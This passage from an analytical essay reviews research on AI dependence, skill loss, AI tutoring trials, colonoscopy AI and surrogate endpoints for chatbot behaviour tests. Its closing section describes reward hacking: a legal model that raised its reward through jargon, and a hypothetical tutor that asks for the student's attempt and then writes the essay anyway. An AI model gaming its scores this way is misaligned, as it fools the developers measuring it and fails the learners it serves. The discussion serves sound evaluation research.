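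*The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, gives a deeper reason not to worry about dependence. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember. To visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga. If we say that Inga knew the address before she recalled it, we should say that Otto knew it before he looked it up.

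If a chatbot can be part of a bookkeeper's mind as the notebook is part of Otto's, then her real ability is 85, and testing her without it is like testing Otto after hiding his notebook. But Clark and Chalmers set conditions for counting something a person consults as part of her mind. Otto always has the notebook with him, can use it easily and automatically trusts what he finds there. He also put the information there himself because he had already accepted it, although Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this condition was essential.

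A chatbot may be as easy to consult as the notebook, but its answers are new to the bookkeeper and sometimes wrong. If she trusts it more automatically, it fits the account of an extended mind better, but she will also accept more of its mistakes.

Even if the argument succeeds, dependence can still be harmful. Taking away Otto's notebook would be like damaging his memory. By the same reasoning, a company that withdrew a chatbot would be taking away part of its users' minds, which would make the 33-point loss more serious.

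Salomon and colleagues asked whether ability belongs to the person or to the person and machine together. They saw a place for considering both how well the two perform together and what the person keeps afterwards, with the latter mattering more in education. That seems right, since a firm with reliable access to a good tool has reason to care mostly about aided performance (A), while a college that certifies bookkeepers has reason to care about unaided performance (U).

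### Reasons to keep a skill

When a machine takes over a task, people often still need the skill to check its work. Suppose a chatbot makes mistakes in 10 of every 100 accounts it prepares. A bookkeeper who catches eight of the bad accounts sends out two, while one who catches only two sends out eight. Assisted performance therefore depends partly on unassisted skill, and may start to fall if that skill falls far enough.

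Checking work may require less skill than doing it. Someone who has forgotten how to do long division can still notice that a calculator's answer is ten times too large. A test of unaided skill should therefore include finding mistakes as well as producing correct work.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that, over three waves of surveys, people's confidence in checking AI answers to difficult problems fell from 85.7 to 68.1 percent. By the third wave, 74 percent consulted AI for such problems. The paper interprets the drop in confidence as a loss of skill, but the surveys didn't measure skill. People may have been just as good at checking as before, but less confident because they had learned how easily they could miss a mistake.

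People may also need the skill when the machine stops working. An autopilot can hand control back to the pilot in conditions it can't handle, so a pilot with little practice may have to fly when flying is hardest. How much this matters depends on what happens if the person fails. It matters less for a trainee who can't write an email without a chatbot, because the trainee can usually wait an hour for the chatbot to come back.

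Some skills are worth having for their own sake. Parfit's list of things that are good for people includes developing one's abilities, which counts even if a machine could do the same work. A desire theorist would ask which skills a person wants to keep. A man who never liked arithmetic loses little by forgetting it, but a novelist who loves writing would lose much if she only edited a chatbot's drafts, even if the chatbot never failed. Before a trial begins, researchers can ask participants which skills they want to keep.

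### Losing a skill and never learning it

Skill erosion can mean that an experienced bookkeeper gets worse or that a beginner fails to improve. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, describes how experienced people can lose skills through a long series of sensible decisions. Each time they hand a task to AI, they save time and little goes wrong, but eventually they are out of practice.

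This kind of loss is easier to notice, because the person once passed tests that she would now fail. It is also easier to fix, at least in principle, by having her practise again. A beginner who has used AI from the first day has no earlier score for comparison, so she and her employer may never find out what she would have learned without it.

A comparison group is essential for beginners, but it also helps with experts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a contested study that compared experienced doctors' unassisted colonoscopies before and after AI became routine. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that could have affected the results. The researchers could have estimated C from doctors in similar clinics without AI.

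### Accepting bad advice

Even a very skilled person may accept whatever a chatbot tells her, perhaps because she is tired or in a hurry. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) describes appropriate reliance as accepting correct recommendations while recognising wrong ones. It notes that people often follow wrong advice when checking it takes effort, and that explanations don't consistently prevent this.

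To measure uncritical acceptance, researchers can mix deliberate mistakes into the AI's advice and count how many of them people accept. They also need to count how much good advice people accept. Suppose two bookkeepers each receive 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

| | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | All suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bookkeeper | 72 of 80 (90%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 88 |
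| Second bookkeeper | 72 of 80 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 78 |

The two bookkeepers accept advice at fairly similar rates overall, but the second is far better at telling good advice from bad. A log of how often people accept a chatbot's suggestions would show little of this difference.

When the answer is a number, researchers can ask for the person's own estimate before showing her the AI's:

weight given to advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

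If someone first estimates a bill at £40, the AI estimates £60 and she settles on £55, she has moved £15 of the £20 towards the AI's estimate, which gives its advice a weight of 0.75. Whether that is too much depends on how accurate she and the AI usually are, so a high weight alone doesn't show that she was uncritical. Until she learns to check the AI's suggestions, a complete beginner who is right half the time would do better to accept them all uncritically if the AI is right 80 percent of the time.

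The number of planted mistakes matters too. If a fifth of the advice in an experiment is obviously wrong, people may become more careful than they are at work, where they might see one mistake a week.

### Emotional and compulsive reliance

People can also rely on a chatbot in ways that have little to do with skill. Someone may rely on it emotionally, needing its comfort to get through a bad evening, or use it compulsively, opening it again and again when she had meant to go to bed. The two often occur together, but a widower might talk to a chatbot for twenty minutes every night for comfort and have no trouble stopping.

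Suh and colleagues define problematic use as use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of their life. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) found such problems in posts from people who felt "addicted" and from others who had deliberately stopped using AI because they thought it was harming their mental health or daily functioning. These posts show that some people are struggling, but we can't tell from them how many, because people without problems have little reason to post.

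Researchers mostly use questionnaires to find out how common these problems are. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 studies of problematic AI use and groups them into work on compulsive use, excessive reliance on AI for thinking, and emotional dependence. Almost all the studies used surveys, and many adapted their questions from scales for other supposed addictions, including social media, smartphones and, in one case, fast food.

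Dagnino and colleagues found that some scales add different problems together. One scale covered finding it hard to stop using ChatGPT, regarding it as an intimate friend, and always preferring it for finding information, but people may prefer it for information only because they find it useful. Another scale was presented as a measure of "functional dependence", but most of its questions were about how far people trusted the AI's answers. Researchers also used scales designed for one kind of dependence to study another, so two studies of "AI dependence" may have measured quite different things.

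### Could you be addicted to your friends?

In *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020) showed how easily a scale can classify ordinary behaviour as an addiction. They took questions from well-known social media addiction scales, replaced social media with "spending time with friends", and gave the new questionnaire to 807 people. They classified 69 percent of them as addicted to their friends.

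The study was a satire, but its methods were standard in the field. The questionnaire was fairly reliable, since people gave similar answers four weeks later, and its scores correlated with personality in plausible ways. The absurd result came partly from the scoring rule. Following earlier studies, Satchell and colleagues counted people as addicted if they answered "neither agree nor disagree" or higher on more than half the questions, so someone who gave that neutral answer every time would count as addicted.

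Results also depend on which questions a scale asks. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) analysed answers to a widely used scale from 190,335 school pupils in 40 countries. It separated the questions about thinking of social media a lot and wanting more of it from the other questions. Scores on those two topics were almost unrelated to psychological problems, sleep or life satisfaction, while scores on the other questions were weakly related to them. Treating the two groups of questions separately fitted the data only slightly better than using a single score. The study is about teenagers and social media, but several AI scales use similar questions.

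The scale in Suh's study has ten statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the average. A programmer who enjoys using AI at work might give a 4 to having AI on her mind, spending more and more time with it and becoming absorbed in it, and a 1 to the other seven. Her score would be (3 × 4 + 7 × 1) ÷ 10 = 1.9. A student who gave a 4 to losing sleep, putting off necessary tasks and hiding his use, and a 1 to the other seven, would also score 1.9. A researcher who saw only the scores could not tell which of them had a problem.

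Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue that nobody should call chatbot use an addiction without convincing evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and difficulty functioning. They found no such evidence in the research then available. This is a sensible standard for a diagnosis, but it may be too strict for deciding whether a product needs fixing. A chatbot that made millions of people lose half an hour of sleep would harm them even if none of them were addicted.

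Scales based on addiction can also miss what users mean by dependence. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 agreed that they were dependent on AI. But those 74 tended to disagree with the statements on existing dependence scales. Like the other respondents, they typically answered "strongly disagree" when asked whether they couldn't bear to lose access.

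The 74 people described habits more than cravings. They asked AI before thinking about a question themselves, and had it do their schoolwork or make their decisions. Some felt their abilities were declining, and one programmer noticed his coding getting worse as he spent more time reviewing code and less writing it. Only five used chatbots for companionship. The group typically turned to AI several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but the length of their sessions did not clearly set them apart.

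These young people may have been describing a loss of skill, which an addiction scale is not designed to detect. They also typically disagreed with the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots", so some may have considered themselves dependent without thinking it was a problem. Testing what they could do without AI would have helped show whether they were right.

### Looking for early signs

Suh and colleagues looked for ways to predict problematic AI use before it became serious. They surveyed 114 adults a year after asking why they used AI: to get things done, for entertainment, for company or to escape their problems. People with stronger motives of any of these kinds reported more problematic use. Those who had wanted company or escape at all scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of problematic use than those who hadn't.

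Problematic use correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties (0.69) than with how often people used it (0.44). The problematic-use scale included a statement about turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which could have inflated the first correlation. But when the researchers removed that statement, emotional use still accounted for much of the link between people's motives and later problems.

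The study is weaker evidence of an early warning than it may seem. The researchers measured problematic use and emotional use only at the end, so either could have come first, and people with strong motives may have had the same problems a year earlier. They also left out the scale's statements about becoming anxious without access and failing to cut down, because another questionnaire in the survey covered similar topics. Those two statements would be among the best for distinguishing people who have lost control of their AI use from people who simply use AI a lot.

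Serious problems were also rare. The average score was 1.62, only seven people scored above the midpoint of 3, and nobody reached 4. People with a mental health condition were less likely to return for the final survey, so the study may have missed some of those most at risk. Older participants reported more problematic use, whereas Dagnino and colleagues found that compulsive use was more common among younger people. Only three of Suh's participants were under 26, so the study provides little evidence about young adults.

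The participants came from an earlier experiment that assigned some of them to talk to AI about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks. A year later, those assigned to talk to AI scored 1.68 for problematic use, compared with 1.52 for those who had carried on as usual. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

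Researchers in a larger study could measure control more directly by asking people each week how much they intended to use a chatbot, then comparing their answers with usage records. Someone who planned to use it for ten hours and did so would count as in control despite heavy use, unlike someone who planned one hour and spent five. Weekly comparisons from the start would show whether people's control had weakened or had always been poor.

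## What happens to people's skills when the AI help is removed?

In Anthropic's survey, Claude users rated themselves slightly less capable in September than in March, but nobody tested what they could do. Other researchers have tested people after taking the AI away, but few measured assisted performance (A), unassisted performance (U) and the comparison group's performance (C) on the same task, and hardly any repeated the test months later.

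### A chatbot and a tutor in Turkish maths lessons

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which took place in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Some classes practised maths problems with ordinary GPT-4, others used a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers, and the rest practised without AI. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. After practising, everyone took an exam without AI.

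Students with ordinary GPT-4 solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than students who practised alone but scored 17 percent lower on the exam, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Students with the tutor solved 127 percent more practice problems but did about as well on the exam as those who practised alone. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that students used ordinary GPT-4 as a "crutch".

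Contractor and Reyes convert the 17 percent drop in exam scores to 0.19 standard deviations and give the standard deviation as 0.277, or about 28 points out of 100. The drop was therefore only about 5 points, from roughly 31 to 26.

All the groups had the same sessions, so extra teaching can't explain the result. But randomization was by classroom rather than by student, so a few unusually strong or weak classes could have affected the result.

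The students' assisted scores came from practice problems and their unassisted scores from an exam, so the difference between them doesn't show how much worse the students would do if they lost the AI. The exam also can't show whether the 5-point gap would have closed or widened by the end of the year.

### Better results, with different comparisons

In *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested an AI tutor on 194 Harvard physics students. Over two weeks, each student learned one topic with the tutor and another in class, in random order. Students learned more with the tutor, and in less time.

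The tutor encouraged students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. The class was a demanding comparison because its students worked on problems together and got feedback. KQED reports that both groups did the same activities, and that Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he planned to use in class.

But the trial had no group that worked through the same activities alone with the notes on paper, so some of the benefit may have come from letting students go at their own pace. The students also took the tests soon after each lesson, and *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that such a short study reveals little about what they would remember later.

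De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, studied 759 secondary school students in Benin City, Nigeria. Some practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. These students attended twelve 90-minute after-school sessions over six weeks, with support from teachers, according to Jaiyeola's *AI seen reducing students two year work to six weeks*.

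De Simone and colleagues report a gain of 0.31 SD, but the test also covered AI and digital skills, which the programme had taught. Contractor and Reyes report gains of 0.24 SD for English alone and 0.21 SD on the school's ordinary end-of-term exam. The exam result is impressive because the researchers didn't design that exam around the programme.

The comparison group had no after-school sessions, while students in the programme got 18 extra hours of English with a teacher in the room. The trial shows that the whole package worked, but the same teachers might have done as well with a textbook. Jaiyeola also reports that students made 1.5 to 2 years' progress in six weeks. If 0.31 SD equals that much progress, an ordinary year of school adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD, so the claim partly reflects how little students usually learn in a year.

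Google's LearnLM Team (2026) ran a trial in Sierra Leone that came closer to giving both groups equal time. It randomly assigned 48 maths classrooms either to use Gemini's Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks or to carry on as usual (Contractor and Reyes). The AI classes scored 0.26 SD higher on a final test without AI. Google was testing its own product, but the team registered its plan in advance. About a fifth of the enrolled students were missing from the analysis.

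### Newer trials

Three studies from 2026 had quite different results. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a university course on mathematical proof in which randomly chosen students got an AI support system earlier in the term than the others. Early access improved homework scores. On a midterm exam without AI, students with early access averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, a difference that was not statistically significant.

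With about 75 students in each group, the 95 percent interval extends roughly 0.3 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. The study therefore can't rule out a modest gain or a loss as large as the one in Turkey. The system's logs wouldn't show whether students in the comparison group used other chatbots.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 SD (95 percent interval 0.18 to 0.48) for students who revised for GCSE science with an AI tutor called Medly instead of revising as usual. But 31 percent of the 929 students who took the first test missed the second (33 percent of the comparison group and 28 percent of the Medly group).

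The higher dropout in the comparison group amounts to about 26 extra missing students. To cancel the gain, those 26 would have had to average about 45 marks, while the rest of their group averaged 11. That is very unlikely, so the extra dropouts alone can't explain the result. The result could still be biased if, for example, struggling students dropped out of the Medly group but stayed in the comparison group.

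In summer 2026, *StudentBench* (2026) compared tutoring by recent AI models, tutoring by humans and no tutoring for people preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. Both knew which questions a student had got wrong on the first test, but neither saw the questions on the second. The AI tutors worked from fairly simple instructions, so they might teach more with better ones. But the tutoring was for a particular test, and a higher score on it doesn't show that students reason better elsewhere.

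| Study | Time and teaching | Effect on unassisted scores (U − C) | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani, plain chatbot | Same sessions | −0.19 SD | A later test |
| Bastani, tutor | Same sessions | −0.01 SD | A later test |
| Kestin | Same activities, less time with the tutor | Positive | C for students working alone |
| Nigeria | 18 extra hours with AI and teachers | +0.24 SD in English | C for students given the same hours without AI |
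| Sierra Leone | AI in half of ordinary lessons | +0.26 SD | U and C for about a fifth of students |
| Proof course | Same course | No clear difference | C once both groups had access |
| GCSE science | AI tutor or usual revision | +0.33 SD | U and C for 31 percent of students |
| *StudentBench* | AI tutor, human tutor or no tutoring | Equivalent gains from AI and human tutors | A later test |

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a longer period, using nearly three years of data from a commercial maths platform after ChatGPT came out. It used differences in how easily AI could do the problems and in whether anyone supervised the students, and concluded that AI had reduced both study time and learning. The study is large and covers ordinary schoolwork, but nobody randomly assigned students to use AI, so other changes during those years could have affected the results.

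### What separates gains from losses?

A chatbot can explain an idea, which helps a student learn more from an hour of study. It can also do the work for her, which takes away some of her reason to study. Contractor and Reyes model both effects mathematically. If a student can hand her essay over to AI, her reading and writing no longer improve it, so she puts less effort into both.

Their Middlebury data fit this account. Students who had ChatGPT do the work scored 1.5 SD above the comparison group on their first essays, but 0.14 SD below it on essays they wrote unaided a week later. Students who used ChatGPT to help them understand the topic scored 0.24 SD above the comparison group on the unaided essays. But only 9 percent of the AI users, or about six people, mainly had ChatGPT do the work, and students chose for themselves how to use it.

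Experiments that randomly steer students towards one kind of use provide better evidence. In Turkey, students with the tutor scored 0.18 SD higher on the exam than students with the plain chatbot. In other experiments that Contractor and Reyes cite, requiring students to take notes raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.14 SD. Giving them a structured sequence of prompts raised scores by 0.78 SD, but that study had only 95 participants.

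Such measures don't always help. Bassner and colleagues (2026) gave programming students either an AI tutor designed to support their thinking, ordinary ChatGPT, or no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but neither learned more than the group without AI. Franco and colleagues (2026) gave some students of Esperanto written advice on using ChatGPT to learn. The advice made them paste questions into ChatGPT less often but did not raise their exam scores.

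Making students wait for help may not improve learning. In Berlin, Fischer and colleagues (2025) gave 334 students economics texts to study. Students who had an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those who had only the text. Students who had to read alone for ten minutes before using the tutor scored 0.13 SD higher than the text-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is a reason not to assume that less help always means more learning, though it doesn't prove that waiting is worse.

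These experiments mostly fit the pattern in *Designing Against Deskilling*, where tutors that hold back answers prevent losses more reliably than they produce gains. The strong results in Nigeria and Sierra Leone may be partly due to teachers fitting the chatbot into their lessons. Neither trial varied the teacher's role, so we can't tell from them how much it mattered.

The time students spend on homework may matter too. Strömberg and colleagues (2026) found that AI use lowered exam scores among Chinese secondary students, mostly among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on their homework as students without AI scored the same. But the fastest students may also have been the least interested in the subject, so slowing them down might not have helped.

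### Learning at work

People who use AI at work may also fail to learn what they would have learned without it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. According to Contractor and Reyes, those who used AI scored substantially worse on a later test without it. Developers who asked the AI to explain the code it had written did better than those who handed over the work or repeatedly asked it to fix errors. The developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or skilled to begin with.

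The test showed that U was below C after the developers had worked with one new library. It didn't show whether the AI group would catch up after using the library for a few months, or whether learning the library without AI and adding AI later would have worked better.

Other studies of work have found lasting benefits. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers, but not junior ones, later did without it. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to recognise a good draft and learn from it. But in a study by Cruces and colleagues (2026), adults with less education kept some of their improvement on a later task without AI, so experience can't be the whole explanation.

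### Colonoscopies in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

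After the centres introduced AI, examinations took place with or without it depending on the date. But every doctor had used AI by then, so the only estimate of C came from the same doctors' earlier patients. Several things besides the AI changed between the two periods:

- Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, an expert in clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that doctors may have been more tired or had less time.
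- The later patients were slightly younger, which would tend to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but the records didn't give a reason for the examination in more than a third of cases.
- The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls. If those rates were partly luck, they would probably have fallen anyway.

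Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends examining the bowel while pulling the camera out. Busier doctors might have spent less time looking.

The detection rate with AI is another reason for caution. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, no better than before AI was introduced, although Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate by an average of 8 points. If the doctors were rushed, or their later patients had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both be lower than expected. A loss of skill or attention could also lower both rates, so the rate with AI doesn't show which explanation is right.

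Three months also seems a short time for doctors to lose skills they had built up over decades, so they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues mention an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using AI. If doctors had come to rely on the AI to point things out, they might have searched less carefully on days without it. That could still harm patients, but it might be much easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

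### A trial that took the AI away again

A review called *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence that doctors get worse at working alone after using AI, and it was the Polish study. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, have since reported a different result from Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

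| | Before AI (C) | With AI (A) | After AI (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After it was removed, the researchers saw no clear gain or loss when they adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' scores did not change significantly at any stage.

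This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95 percent interval runs from about 23 percent to about 31 percent, which includes both a fall and a rise. A fall to 23 percent would be nearly as large as the one in Poland, although the two studies counted different things.

The less experienced doctors' results are harder to interpret because the periods before and after AI were an average of 17 months apart, and ordinary improvement over that time could hide a loss of skill. Detection did not clearly rise with time in this study, which makes a hidden loss less likely, but a comparison with similar doctors who never used AI would have been a better test.

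Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after a hospital introduced it. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster than before. Three years of ordinary practice could also have improved their skills, so the study doesn't show that AI helped.

### Later tests, new tasks and recovery

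Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 experiments on AI and learning, but list a separate retention test for only one. In that experiment, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) taught programming to 69 children aged 10 to 17, some of whom could have AI write code for them. Over ten sessions, the AI group did 1.67 standard deviations (SD) better on the practice tasks. The groups did about equally well on a test without AI straight afterwards. A week later, the AI group was 0.41 SD ahead at modifying code, though this result is uncertain with so few children.

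Delaying a test can make it fairer as well as harder. At Middlebury, nobody was allowed to use AI on the test straight after the session, but students who had been allowed it during the session were more likely to break the rules. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this rule-breaking accounts for 17 to 22 percent of the gain measured on that test. On the test a week later, proctors saw no rule-breaking and no student reported any, so the smaller gain on the later test is better evidence that students had learned something.

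Researchers know even less about whether people can apply what they learned to new tasks. For the second Middlebury essay, participants answered a different question about the same topic. The AI group scored 0.24 SD higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The ordinary school exam in Nigeria is stronger evidence, but it tested the same subject. Neither study shows whether using AI makes someone better or worse at learning an unrelated subject.

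Using AI in one subject might affect how people learn others by changing how long they are willing to struggle with a problem. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which AI improved people's performance in maths and reading, but they gave up sooner and did worse once it was removed. This reluctance to persist could harm learning in many subjects if it lasted, but it would matter much less if it faded by the next morning.

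The evidence on recovery is even weaker. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. That would explain why the two studies disagree. But the Norwegian researchers did not test the doctors without AI during the months they were using it, so they can't show that the doctors had lost any skill to recover. They also combined all the examinations from the final period, so a dip in the first few weeks followed by a quick recovery could have looked like no change.

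## What would a validated protocol contain?

A chatbot that asks for a student's own attempt before answering might score well on a behaviour test, but the score is only a proxy until someone shows that adding the behaviour leaves people better off. ImpactBench has 15 metrics for whether a chatbot does a learner's thinking for her, but Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that they can't know the long-term consequences of the behaviours they count.

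Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades. They can't always wait to see who has a stroke or who lives longest, so they measure something quicker, such as blood pressure or tumour size, and call it a surrogate endpoint. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) reports that 17 to 78 percent of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition. Doctors use the term even when trials haven't validated the substitute, so many surrogate endpoints are only proxies.

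### Heart drugs that improved the proxy and raised deaths

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats, which can turn into a fatal rhythm. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

The researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 75 percent of them. Only these patients, who had already done well on the proxy, entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5 percent), according to NEJM Journal Watch. The researchers stopped giving both drugs, but they couldn't explain how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

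*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes an earlier, smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, in which 9 of 48 patients on the drug died within six weeks, compared with 1 of 47 on a placebo. Among the patients whom the researchers could still measure in the sixth week, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe rhythm problems, compared with 13 of 34 on the placebo. The researchers concluded that the drug was effective against irregular heartbeats and noted that they hadn't designed the trial to study survival. Researchers testing a chatbot could make a similar mistake if they measured only the people still using it.

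Extra heartbeats can signal danger even if suppressing them with a drug does no good. Similarly, students whose chatbot asks good questions might do well because careful teachers chose that chatbot. Adding the same questions to another chatbot might not help students, or might annoy them into giving up.

### From Prentice's criteria to many trials

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict definition under which a proxy counts as a surrogate only if testing whether a treatment changes the proxy is also a valid way to test whether it changes the outcome. The proxy must therefore capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Once researchers know how a patient did on the proxy, also knowing which treatment she had should not help them predict her risk.

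Suppose the proxy is how many minutes a student spends on her own attempt. If this proxy captures the chatbot's full effect on exam scores, students who spent ten minutes should do equally well on a later exam whether or not their chatbot asked for an attempt. If those who were asked do worse, perhaps because the questions irritated them and they stopped concentrating, the proxy doesn't capture part of the chatbot's effect.

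Manyara and colleagues consider Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Meeting them doesn't prove that improving the proxy improves the outcome, because the two may share a cause. A keen student, for example, may both spend longer on her attempts and do better in exams. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* discusses the resulting "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves a proxy associated with better outcomes, yet makes outcomes worse.

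*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) points out a further problem with behaviour tests. The test scores a model's replies, while the outcome is measured in a person, so researchers don't have both measurements for the same individual.

Researchers can get round this by comparing whole trials. If many trials each change the behaviour by a different amount, researchers can check whether the trials that raise the score most also help people most. Blood pressure does well on this check. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger falls in blood pressure went with larger falls in strokes, heart failure and deaths. In one review of surrogate endpoints in cancer, the treatment's effect on the endpoint correlated strongly (0.85 or more) with its effect on survival for only 23 percent of the endpoints.

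Schultzberg applied the idea to language models, using 183 experiments that had measured clicks on headlines from the website Upworthy. A judge model rated how clearly each headline conveyed what readers would get. After a correction for noise, differences in the ratings explained only about 2 percent of the variation in the effect on clicks. A precise score can therefore be nearly useless for predicting a particular outcome. This doesn't show that behaviour tests in general are poor predictors, because the study tested only whether clarity predicts clicks, and neither is a measure of wellbeing.

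When researchers compare trials, noise makes a real relationship between score and outcome look weaker than it is. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the true effects on the score explain 60 percent of the variation in the true effects on the outcome, but the estimate from noisy measurements is only 24 percent. Mixing different kinds of behaviour can make the relationship look stronger than it is. Suppose changes to tutoring produce small rises in both score and outcome, while changes to companionship produce large rises in both. The pooled data would show a strong relationship even if the score did not predict the outcome within either kind. Researchers should therefore decide which behaviours belong together before they see the results.

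### Why a validated score can stop working

Suppose the trials show that chatbots with higher scores for asking first leave people better off. If a developer then rewards a model during training for scoring well, the scores might stop predicting that benefit. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

Any score reflects both the quality of the reply and error in the test. Ordinary replies with high scores are mostly good. But training searches a far wider range of replies, including kinds the test's designers never considered. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that superficial features can then dominate the score.

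According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the damage this does depends on how large the errors can get. If real quality varies more at the extremes than the errors do, the highest-scoring replies will still be good. If the errors can be much larger, the top scores will go mostly to replies the test overrates. Training harder then stops helping and can eventually make the model worse.

*Better Call Reward* (2026), for example, trained a model on legal questions and rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 rounds of scoring, the reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while a measure of what the researchers wanted stayed near zero. Jargon is an obviously poor measure of legal reasoning, so the experiment shows what this failure looks like but not how common it is.

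A model trained to ask for attempts could learn to write "What have you tried so far?" and then produce the whole essay, whatever the student replied. It would score high on any test that only checked for the question. Developers can make this less likely by keeping the test conversations and the judge model out of training. If they train on the score, they need a new trial, because the old one tested models that hadn't been trained on it.

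### Specifying and testing one behaviour

To see what a protocol would involve, take the behaviour of asking for the user's own attempt before answering. A definition that two strangers could apply in the same way might have four parts:

- When someone asks for help with a task she is trying to learn, the assistant asks for her attempt or first idea before giving any of the answer.
- It responds to what she wrote, for example by pointing out the step where she went wrong.
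- If she declines to try, it offers one hint, then gives the answer if she still wants it.
- It answers immediately in an emergency, when the user only wants a simple fact, or when she has turned the behaviour off.

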